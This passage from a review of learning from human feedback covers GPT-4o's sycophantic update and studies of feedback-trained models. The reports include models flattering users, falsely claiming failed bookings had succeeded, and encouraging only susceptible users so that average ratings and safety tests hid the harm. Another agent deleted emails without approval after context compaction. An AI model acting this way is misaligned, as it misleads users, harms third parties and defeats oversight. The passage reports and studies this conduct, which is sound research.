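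Besides adding users' thumbs ratings as a reward signal, the update changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably increased the sycophancy further. OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence that memory does so broadly.

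OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. The update's contents, the dates and the test results are documented, but the cause of the flattery is conjecture. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### The checks before release

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a new model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured it.

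A few experts were uneasy about the update, but its metrics were good. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem. It relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, in the same kind of people. Even if none of the participants had given feedback used in training, they were all judging the model as the people it flattered.

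### The person who rates and the person who is absent

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that he shouted at his sister for arriving late to dinner, and asks whether he was right. He may well press thumbs-up if the reply takes his side. His sister would object to that reply but, like the car's owner in the hotwiring example, she cannot rate it. If the reply suggests that he apologise, he may press thumbs-down, and the software records a fault. A million such ratings would give a more precise estimate than a thousand, but only of what the person asking likes to hear.

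Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how people rate flattering advice and how it affects their relations with others. They first tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

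The models also endorsed harmful actions, such as forging a signature, in 47% of the replies that clearly took a side. A typical model took a side on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the total.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum, in which readers had blamed the writer, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models do, or not to. The table gives the effect of the flattering version in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

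| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given flattering advice. Training a model on the quality ratings would have pushed it towards the advice that was worse for the other person.

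Asking users a more careful question might not help. Participants often described the flattering models as objective, fair or honest, so ratings of fairness could be biased in the same way as thumbs ratings. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI gave lower ratings, but the flattery influenced their judgement just as much.

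The experiments compare endorsement with disapproval and have no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as endorsement. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. In the live chats, no independent judge assessed who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have had good reason to feel surer that they were right. The researchers measured intentions and letters immediately afterwards, but did not track whether people reconciled.

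### Training on simulated users' thumbs

OpenAI changed several things at once, but an earlier study had isolated the effect of training on simulated users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, the software gathered conversations with the current model, marked those with especially good or bad ratings and retrained the model on them. The training method, KTO, can learn from single replies marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs ratings better than methods that need preference comparisons.

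The researchers chose four settings in which they expected ratings to mislead:

- Therapy-like conversations: users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and liked replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- Bookings: the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- Advice on a first harmful act: users weren't sure whether to try something such as smoking, and were happier later in the conversation if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks.
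- Political questions: users revealed their opinions in what they asked. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with training. It also appeared in models from Google's Gemma 2 family with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible to harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sensible advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart from details about the users, and behaved badly only with the susceptible ones. A hypothetical example shows why ratings reward this. If 90% of susceptible users and 20% of others give an encouraging reply a thumbs-up, and 20% of susceptible users and 70% of others do so for a sensible reply, then giving everyone sensible advice gets 69.0% approval and encouraging everyone gets 21.4%. Encouraging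 only the susceptible users gets 70.4%. A company that watched the average would see a small improvement and no sign of harm.

General tests didn't reliably reveal the problem either. Training often left the models' scores for sycophancy and toxic language unchanged, including when only 2% of users were susceptible. OpenAI's offline tests may have missed the flattery for a similar reason, since a test finds such behaviour only if its prompts resemble the conversations in which the model learned it.

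Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed examples from safety training into the data. These examples made up as much as 75% of the data and improved the models' scores on safety tests, but did little to reduce the harm. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about its success and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

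These results show the effect of training on misleading ratings, but not how often real people give them. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that the setting with first harmful acts is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough for training to produce bad behaviour, and the 2% result supports this. Cheng and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence, since their participants were ordinary adults who still preferred the flattering advice. Together, the two studies make OpenAI's conjecture about the ratings quite likely, but neither shows how much of GPT-4o's behaviour the ratings explain.

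A model can mislead paid annotators too, but Williams and colleagues point out that it usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. It can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages, and any memory of past conversations, give the model much more information about what that person wants to hear.

### What BlenderBot 3 learned from its users

Developers still have good reasons to want feedback from users. Before chatbots were widely used, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) described a question-answering program that learned from its mistakes while it talked with people, including workers recruited online. Its questions were factual, so the people teaching it could check its answers against the facts, which someone asking for advice about a quarrel usually can't do.

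*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that Meta put on a public website and planned to keep improving from its conversations. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 of these conversations from August to November 2022 and trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and pick a reason for a thumbs-down. About 31% of users gave some feedback, but they rated fewer than 5% of replies.

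The researchers had three paid workers judge a sample of the replies, which shows how far users' ratings agree with an outsider's opinion:

| User's reaction to the reply | Share that paid workers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38.4% |

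The share of good replies was only 7 percentage points higher among those with a thumbs-up than among those with no reaction, but it was 29 to 44 points lower among those with a thumbs-down for a named fault. Disapproval was therefore much more informative to the developers than approval, which fits OpenAI's remark that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ignoring every thumbs-up would not stop flattery, though, because users can also give a thumbs-down to a frank reply.

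Users also left most inappropriate replies unmarked. The researchers classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety program had flagged more than 5% of its messages. In ordinary conversations, paid workers judged 0.59% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate, about six times the share that users had marked. In adversarial ones, they judged 2.4% inappropriate, about 23 times the share that users had marked. Some of these users were trying to provoke an offensive reply, so they had no reason to complain when they got one. Similarly, a user who wants flattery has no reason to complain about a flattering reply.

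BlenderBot 3x was clearly better than BlenderBot 3. Judges rated 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for the older model. This closes 62% of the gap between BlenderBot 3 and a chatbot with no bad replies. Users' own messages would be a poor standard of comparison, since paid workers judged only 75.4% of them good even in ordinary conversations.

To find out which data helped, Xu and colleagues trained several versions of a smaller model and scored their replies with a reward model:

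| Training data added | Replies scored as good |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| The chatbot's earlier replies, without ratings | 84.2% |
| Users' thumbs used directly | 85.1% |
| A reward model trained on users' thumbs | 89.5% |
| A reward model that also learned from paid workers and safety data | 90.4% |
| The same reward model, two rounds | 94.5% |

Training directly on users' thumbs ratings did little to improve the chatbot, because so few replies had ratings. A reward model trained on the same ratings could label every reply, and its labels produced most of the improvement in the first round. The scores probably overstate the quality of the last two versions, because the reward model that labelled their training data also scored the results. Even so, users' ratings evidently helped the chatbot stay on topic and make sense.

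Training with the reward model did not make the small model safer. In the most adversarial conversations, 64.2% of its replies were safe before this training and 59.8% were safe afterward. Xu and colleagues had to correct this separately. They used a safety program, retrained with paid workers' labels on the website's conversations, to find unsafe replies, and replaced those replies with polite changes of subject. They also trained the model not to change the subject in harmless conversations. This raised the share of safe replies to 99.6% without lowering the reward model's score. An earlier attempt with one stock sentence had cut that score to 39.7%, apparently because the model used the sentence everywhere.

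This is good evidence that learning from a deployed chatbot can reduce inappropriate replies. But the users mainly supplied the situations, and paid workers made many of the judgements about what was unsafe.

### Why removing trolls doesn't remove flattery

Some users rate replies carelessly or try to teach a chatbot bad behaviour. To find them, Xu and colleagues trained a model on part of the users' ratings and had it predict the rest. They removed all feedback from any user whose ratings disagreed with the predictions too often. The reward model trained on the remaining feedback predicted paid workers' judgements correctly 82.0% of the time, up from 80.7%.

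*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) shows how much such filtering could achieve. In its simulations, half the people who labelled messages as safe or unsafe were trolls who gave false labels. A program trained on everyone's labels misclassified 31% of messages. Removing all the trolls' data cut the error rate to 8%, compared with 4% when there were no trolls and no data had to be removed. The 8% is a best case, because in practice researchers would have to infer who the trolls are.

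Neither approach would remove the ratings that reward flattery, because the people who give them are sincere and consistent. A filter based on disagreement could make the flattery worse. Suppose that 80 of 100 users approve of replies that take their side and 20 mark such replies down. A model trained on all 100 users' ratings will predict approval, so the 20 will look unreliable and the filter may delete their ratings. The remaining data would be cleaner, but a chatbot trained on it would flatter users more. To correct this, developers need judgements from people outside the conversation, such as raters who check replies against a written rule.

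### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems, even if user trials look good and the only evidence is an expert's impression. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce updates with their known limitations. Under these rules, the testers' unease in April could have stopped the update.

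The new checks help OpenAI to catch a flattering model but don't remove the incentive that may have produced it. To address that incentive, OpenAI planned to change how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when bad advice eventually harms the user, for instance after an impulsive decision, but probably less when it harms somebody else. A man who never apologised to his sister may still be satisfied with the advice a year later, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

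OpenAI also planned to let users choose between several default personalities and give feedback during a conversation to influence it. That could suit people who want a blunter chatbot, but it would also let others ask for more agreement. The company was also exploring ways to include "broader, democratic feedback" in ChatGPT's default behaviour. This could give people other than the flattered user a say, but OpenAI didn't explain how it would collect such feedback or how much weight it would give it relative to thumbs ratings.

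## Agents corrected in words after training

Users can correct an agent built on a language model without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A user's comment becomes part of the context, the text the model reads before its next reply or action, and software can save the comment as a rule for later conversations. OpenAI similarly left GPT-4o's weights unchanged when it tried to curb the model's flattery with a new system prompt.

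A comment in an agent's context can take effect from the next reply, without the data, training and tests needed to change the model's weights. The comment affects only agents that read it, while new weights affect everyone who uses the model. A stored rule lasts until somebody deletes it, but undoing a weight change requires retraining the model or restoring an old version.

Training a model on a comment can also change its behaviour where the comment doesn't apply. *RLVF* (2024) reports this problem in models trained on short written comments with existing methods. Its own method, which adds examples of behaviour to preserve, greatly reduced the problem. Training can lose detail from the comment as well. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks training methods by how much of a comment they keep, from the full criticism down to a single number, for example when a robot waiter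 turns a spoken complaint into −1.

### Whether agents answer a challenge

Moltbook is a newly launched public forum whose participants are AI agents. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied what these agents did when another participant challenged them. They collected three weeks of comments from early 2026 and compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on similar topics. Their main Reddit data came from 2018 to 2021, before chatbots wrote much of the text online.

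The challengers on Moltbook were also agents, so the results are evidence about whether agents repair what they have said, not about how they respond to human feedback. An agent that ignores a stranger's post might still obey its owner.

Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as a challenge if it disputed a comment's correctness, evidence, meaning or appropriateness. A repair was an attempt to resolve the issue by clarifying, correcting oneself, giving evidence, or apologising and adjusting. Software first identified challenges by phrases such as "that's wrong" and repairs by phrases such as "I meant" or "sorry". Because a phrase search can miss a repair or count an empty apology as one, two language models also read the discussions after 1,005 Moltbook challenges and 500 Reddit ones.

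| What followed a challenge | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Anybody replied | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| The challenged author returned | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| The author replied directly with a repair phrase | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Substantive repair, according to GPT-5.4 | 47.4% | 2.4% |
| Substantive repair, according to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 1.5% |

The two models give different estimates of how common repair is on Reddit, but in both sets of estimates it is at least about 15 times as common there as on Moltbook. GPT-5.4's figures include repairs by bystanders. When the researchers counted only repairs made by the challenged author on returning to the thread, the rates were 34.4% on Reddit and 0.4% (four cases) on Moltbook.

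Many of the Moltbook "challenges" were probably not challenges. GPT-5.4 confirmed only 22% of those it checked, compared with 66% on Reddit. In the researchers' example of an unanswered challenge, one agent praises a point about human values and another explains what it implies for AI development. The second comment contains "stop", a word on the search list, but seems to extend the discussion rather than dispute anything. Correcting for such errors reduces the difference in reply rates from about 33-fold to 11-fold, which is still large.

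The forum's structure explains much of the silence. On Reddit, 66.3% of comments were replies to other comments, compared with 6.4% on Moltbook. Moltbook comments that challenged nobody rarely got replies either. To separate the models' behaviour from the forum's effect, Zhang and colleagues had four language models write 48,000 replies under different conditions. GPT-5.4 used a repair phrase in 40.9% of replies when it could see the challenge and in 7.8% when it couldn't. When it saw an uncritical comment of the same length instead, the rate was 7.3%, so the increase came from the disagreement rather than the extra text.

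A correction in words can affect an agent only if it reaches the agent's context. Even then, a repair phrase doesn't show that the agent has changed. A comparison of later comments from 234 challenged Moltbook agents and 234 similar unchallenged agents found no significant difference in cautious wording, in how often the agents challenged others, or in comment length. Challenged Reddit users did change slightly, but equally large changes appeared around dummy dates before the challenge, so the challenge probably wasn't the cause.

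### From a comment to a rule to a motion

A robot can keep a comment after the conversation ends. The navigation system in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* does this in five steps:

1. A model that can interpret images describes the robot's surroundings, including the type of room, the lighting, any people, and the objects and their rough distances.
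2. A person comments in ordinary language, for example by asking the robot to go more slowly in dim light.
3. A language model turns the comment into a rule for that kind of situation. It can add a rule, change an old one or delete one that the new comment contradicts. Its instructions forbid rules that conflict with reaching the goal or avoiding collisions.
4. Another language model picks the rules that fit the current scene and translates them into four weights from 0 to 1. These cover route efficiency, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed.
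5. The driving policy reads the weights and chooses the robot's movements.

The policy doesn't need retraining because it has already learned to drive under many combinations of weights. In training, it received a separate reward for each objective, multiplied by that objective's weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct route scores 1.0 for efficiency and 0.2 for distance from people, while a detour scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 for efficiency and 0.2 for distance, the direct route has the higher total, 0.84 to 0.66. If a comment changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.9, the detour has the higher total, 1.05 to 0.58. A robot trained on comparisons of recorded paths would usually need new training to make that change.

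The researchers tested the system on a real robot, with five runs per condition. When they asked it to keep away from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in an office, from 1.42 to 2.01 in a kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 in a supermarket.

Other requests had side effects. Asking for efficiency in the kitchen shortened the robot's route from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but its average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, so the trip would have taken about 33 seconds instead of 14.

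The robot is also slow to respond to a complaint. Describing the scene takes about 9.6 seconds, updating the rules 5.9 and calculating the weights 3.3, or about 19 seconds in total. The robot keeps driving with its old weights during that time. Its normal trip in the office took only about 12 seconds, so a complaint made during a trip would have helped only people the robot passed later.

In a separate study, 24 participants looked at pictures of rooms, said how a robot should move there and rated the resulting rules. They gave the rules from the better of two language models 6.35 out of 7 for ease of interpretation. The researchers did not run these participants' preferences on the robot, and they report no ratings of its driving. The tests show that a comment can become a readable rule and that such rules can change how the robot moves, but not that people found the new behaviour more acceptable.

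A rule also works only if the robot recognises the situation. In a test on 70 pictures, the researchers' chosen image model identified the room type 98.6% of the time but only 53.6% of the objects. A rule about bedrooms should therefore be more reliable than one about glass bottles.

### Told the norm and still breaking it

Even an agent that has read the right rule may not follow it. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 550 simulated everyday tasks, such as fetching a parcel where people are queuing. Each task had an acceptable and an unacceptable solution. When they were not told the norm, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. A broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%.

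With one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, Zhao and colleagues also compared other kinds of help:

| Text added to the task | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms retrieved from a large collection | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Cue that a small model generated from the image and task | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
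| Description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Retrieved norms barely helped, which suggests that correcting an agent with a long list of general rules may not work well. But nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms suited the scene, so the problem may have been the search rather than Gemini's use of the results. The generated cues named the right norm in 67.3% of cases and helped much more than the retrieved norms. Descriptions of the scene helped even more, although some came close to stating the rule. For example, one included an instruction to consider whether to enter a bedroom even though the door was open.

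The benefit of an exact rule varied widely between tasks. Across the three models, telling the agent to use the pedestrian crossing raised compliance only from 37.3% to 38.7%. When the agent had to ask for directions, telling it not to interrupt a conversation raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which it both complied and asked somebody fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. With the rule, the agent avoided interrupting but failed to ask for directions in half the trials, so a correction can stop rude behaviour but also keep the agent from doing its task.

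Zhao and colleagues caution that the scores describe behaviour in this benchmark rather than social alignment in general. The scenes are synthetic and the tasks short, with no noisy sensors or relationships that develop over time. The norms aren't universal across cultures, and some overlap with formal regulations. The researchers also tested retrieved and generated cues with only one model. The exact rules probably show verbal correction at close to its best, because people who knew which norm applied supplied each one with the task. A user's comment from last week may be vaguer, and the agent has to work out whether it still applies.

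### Apologies, overreach and contradictions

An agent can acknowledge a complaint without dealing with it. Zhang and colleagues examined eight Moltbook authors who returned after a challenge. Both language models classified four cases as substantive repair and three as only praise, self-promotion or a joke, and they disagreed about the last. Eight cases are too few to estimate how common empty replies are. None of these studies followed an agent from an apology to the next similar situation, so they do not show how often an agent apologises and then repeats the offence.

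There is much better evidence that agents apply stored preferences too widely. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the saved preferences of invented users, such as a humorous tone or bold text, and had them write formal messages to recipients such as tax officials. Human annotators had marked which preferences suited each message and left out debatable cases. In one bank loan application, a model greeted the loan officer as "Financial Wizard". GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the unsuitable preferences and Gemini 3 Pro 86%.

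Adding an instruction to use only suitable preferences cut Gemini's rate of misuse to 13% and GPT-5.2's to 22%, while barely reducing their use of suitable ones. Asking models to reason first increased both suitable and unsuitable use in the two model families that Yoon and colleagues tested this way. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) similarly reports that when users had several stored preferences, models did about 40% worse than people at judging which ones applied. For example, when asked for a present for a cat, one model drifted towards party ideas because the user liked lively reunions.

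Attaching a situation to each rule, as the navigation system does, should reduce such mistakes, but it doesn't settle what to do when people want different things in the same situation. If one resident asks a robot to keep well away from her in the kitchen and another tells it to stop taking detours there, the system may delete the first rule because it contradicts the second, leaving the robot to follow only the later request. The researchers say the robot should ask the user about such conflicts, but they haven't tested this.

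Most assistants aren't designed for several people. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) points out that standard chat formats put all human input under a single "user" role. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent gets contradictory instructions from a chief executive and an engineer and must recognise which of them has authority. Rank can reasonably settle a dispute about company policy, but it is a poor way to decide whether a robot is in somebody's way. The nurse whom a hospital robot ordered out of a lift may have had little authority over its settings, yet she was the person it affected. None of these studies measured how well an agent reconciles conflicting complaints about its social behaviour.

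### When the agent's memory drops the comment

A comment can also disappear mid-task, when a conversation gets too long for the model's context and software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had an agent suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, a neutral prompt such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 sessions.

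The summary omitted the user's instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). It deleted emails in only two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

In a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Many of the long test conversations were unrelated conversations joined together, which may have made the instructions easier to lose. But in 126 cases taken from real software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%.

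Summaries mainly preserve the goal and the progress so far, because the agent needs these to continue. A comment about manners usually concerns how to do the task, so the agent can continue without it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

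Wang and colleagues extracted such instructions and added them to each summary unchanged. This kept over 90% of them, and models then chose the compliant option in 93% to 96% of test questions. The questions offered only two options, so compliance in open-ended work may be lower. Separate storage also preserves bad rules. If a rule wrongly led the agent to joke with the loan officer, the agent will keep joking in formal letters until somebody finds and deletes the rule. This is a good reason to store rules in plain language that users can read.

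## Choices that affect the quality of ratings

An agent that stores a user's comment word for word also stores any mistake in it. Agents that learn from buttons, sliders or choices between clips also learn from users' mistakes. Raters make some of these mistakes on their own, but several experiments show how developers cause others through the way they collect ratings.

### What people mean by a press

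In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 players teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. Players could drag the mouse at any time to give a score between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to attach the score to it. The instructions described the scores as feedback and said that players couldn't tell the robot what to do.

Many players gave the robot directions anyway. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint to use that object next. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object scores to the last object the robot had used.

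The algorithm applied every score to what the robot had just done. Suppose the robot has just put down the eggs, and a player rewards the bowl with +1 to suggest using it. With the study's learning rate of 0.3, the value of putting down the eggs rises from 0 to 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays the same. A learning rule needs a separate channel to use such hints, like the one the Tetris agents had for social feedback.

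On average, 69.8% of a player's scores were positive. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly. Some said they thought it would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that players stopped giving negative scores because the robot didn't visibly react to them.

Because raters are generous, an agent whose rewards are added up can score higher by doing more things, as the museum guide could by making tours longer. One remedy is to subtract each rater's average from their ratings. If 70% of a rater's presses are +1 and 30% are −1, the average is +0.4, so praise counts as +0.6 and criticism as −1.4. But if the agent deserved most of the praise, this correction penalises it unfairly.

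Players also changed how they gave feedback as they learned how the robot responded. They sent more scores per action over the first three quarters of training, and some explained that they had realised the scores were helping. Many stopped attaching scores to objects once they noticed it made no difference.

In *Leveraging Human Inputs in Interactive Machine Learning for Human Robot Interaction*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2017) had 20 people rate actions in a similar baking task on a slider from −1 to 1. Of the 7,364 scores, 2,653 were exactly 1, 1,337 were 0 and 899 were −1. They conclude that people rated actions simply as good, neutral or bad, although a third of the scores were other values.

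The paper offers three possible reasons for the extreme ratings: the right action was usually obvious, a slider makes the extremes easy to reach, and participants had only two seconds per action. Whatever the reason, a learning rule for such ratings shouldn't depend on fine differences between them. A robot that has to distinguish slight rudeness from serious rudeness may get −1 for both.

### Feedback that depends on past behaviour

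Raters may also judge an action by what the agent usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this by having online workers train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. Workers scored each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that took a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The workers' scores for its first step were:

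| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers therefore tended to praise a step when the dog taking it had behaved badly before, and to punish the same step when either of the other two dogs took it. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls such feedback "policy-dependent". TAMER assumes that a trainer's score for an action does not depend on how the agent normally behaves.

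MacGlashan and colleagues designed a learning rule called COACH, which treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage:

advantage = value of taking this action − value of acting as the agent usually does

Suppose that cutting through a conversation is worth 1 to the drinks robot's trainer, squeezing past the group is worth 2 and going around is worth 3. Squeezing past has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1 when the robot always cuts through, but 2 − 3 = −1 once it always goes around. A trainer can therefore praise squeezing past at first and punish it later without changing their mind about what each route is worth.

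COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback. The change is proportional to the size of the feedback, and is larger for actions the agent rarely takes, because these have fewer chances to receive feedback. If the trainer gives no feedback, the policy doesn't change, whereas the school robot treated its teacher's silence as approval.

An agent trained with TAMER can get worse after praise. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many quick rewards, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once, and it drove forward. Suppose TAMER predicts a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving. A reward of +1 for staying is 4 less than predicted, so with a step size of 0.6 the prediction for staying falls from 5 to 2.6,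 below the prediction for moving. Under COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

The dog experiment supports COACH's central idea better than its exact formula. An "alright" dog that takes its usual detour is no better or worse than before, so its advantage is zero, but the workers rated it −18.3 on average. Perhaps they were also comparing it with the ideal route. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH, describes feedback as a comparison with the trainer's desired policy. That description fits the "alright" dog's score, but not the praise for the dog that had been bad.

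COACH learned five behaviours on the wheeled robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only three. But one of the researchers did the training, so the test doesn't show how well COACH would work with ordinary users.

Policy-dependent feedback makes ratings collected during training a poor measure of progress. If guests expect more of the drinks robot as its behaviour improves, 70% of their presses may be positive in both the first week and the tenth. To measure the improvement, researchers could mix recordings from both weeks and show them to new raters without saying which is which. Old ratings can also make a reward model less accurate, because guests who once praised the robot for squeezing past may now object when it does so.

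### Who rates, and how far they agree

Feedback also depends on who gives it. Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022) describe in *Mind Your Manners!* how they built MannersDB, the collection of household scenes with acceptability scores. They generated 1,000 pictures of a living room in a simulator and used 750 of them to train and test their models. The pictures varied in the number and position of people, children and animals, in whether people stood in a group, and in whether music was playing.

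In each picture, the robot was about to work either within a circle or along an arrow. Annotators scored eight actions for a circle or eight for an arrow. That makes 16 actions in all, but seven activities appear in both lists. About 15 people scored each scene from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate"). They also had to say whether a child or an animal was present, which helped catch people who weren't looking at the picture.

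Tjomsland and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. For a single annotator, this is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between scenes. The rest comes from differences between annotators and from chance. They also calculated the correlation for the average of a scene's scores:

| Action | One annotator | Average of a scene's annotators |
|---|---|---|
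| Mopping within the circle | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Vacuuming within the circle | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Carrying big objects within the circle | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Starting a conversation | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Carrying drinks within the circle | 0.05 | 0.38 |

One person's opinion was thus a weak guide to how a scene affected acceptability, even for mopping. The low figure for drinks may mean that people disagreed, or that carrying drinks was about equally acceptable in every scene, which would leave little variation for the scenes to explain. The researchers call such actions less intrusive and more ambiguous.

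Most actions got higher scores the farther the robot was from the nearest person, and distance mattered most for vacuuming, mopping and carrying big objects. These actions were most acceptable when neither the robot nor the nearest person faced the other.

Starting a conversation followed the opposite pattern. It scored highest when the robot and the person faced each other, and its score fell steadily with distance. Tjomsland and colleagues were surprised that it scored highest in the closest zone, which people normally keep for family and partners, because earlier research suggested that people would want the robot a little farther away. Perhaps annotators who only looked at a picture didn't feel how close the robot was.

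Averaging the annotators' scores produced a usable training signal, and the models predicted the averages with a typical error of about half a point. But the models' predictions could miss finer judgements. In one scene where people stood close around the robot, annotators considered carrying warm food less appropriate than carrying cold food or drinks. The predictions didn't reflect this difference.

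Tjomsland and colleagues describe the annotators only as a varied group of English speakers. MannersDB therefore can't show whether people in other cultures would give the same scores, or whether parents would judge a robot near a child differently than other adults do.

People can also use different standards even when they share a goal. *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 36 people scored a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. A player has to find three cards on which each feature (number, shape, colour and fill) is either the same on all three or different on all three. Everyone saw the same mistakes and wanted the robot to find the right cards.

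Nearly every correct answer got a 10, but scores for mistakes varied widely. Nine people gave credit only for how many of the right cards the robot had picked, seven gave credit only for how many of the four features met the rule, and 20 gave credit for both. If the robot picks two of the three right cards but none of the features meets the rule, a person who counts cards will give a fairly high score, while one who counts features will give a very low one.

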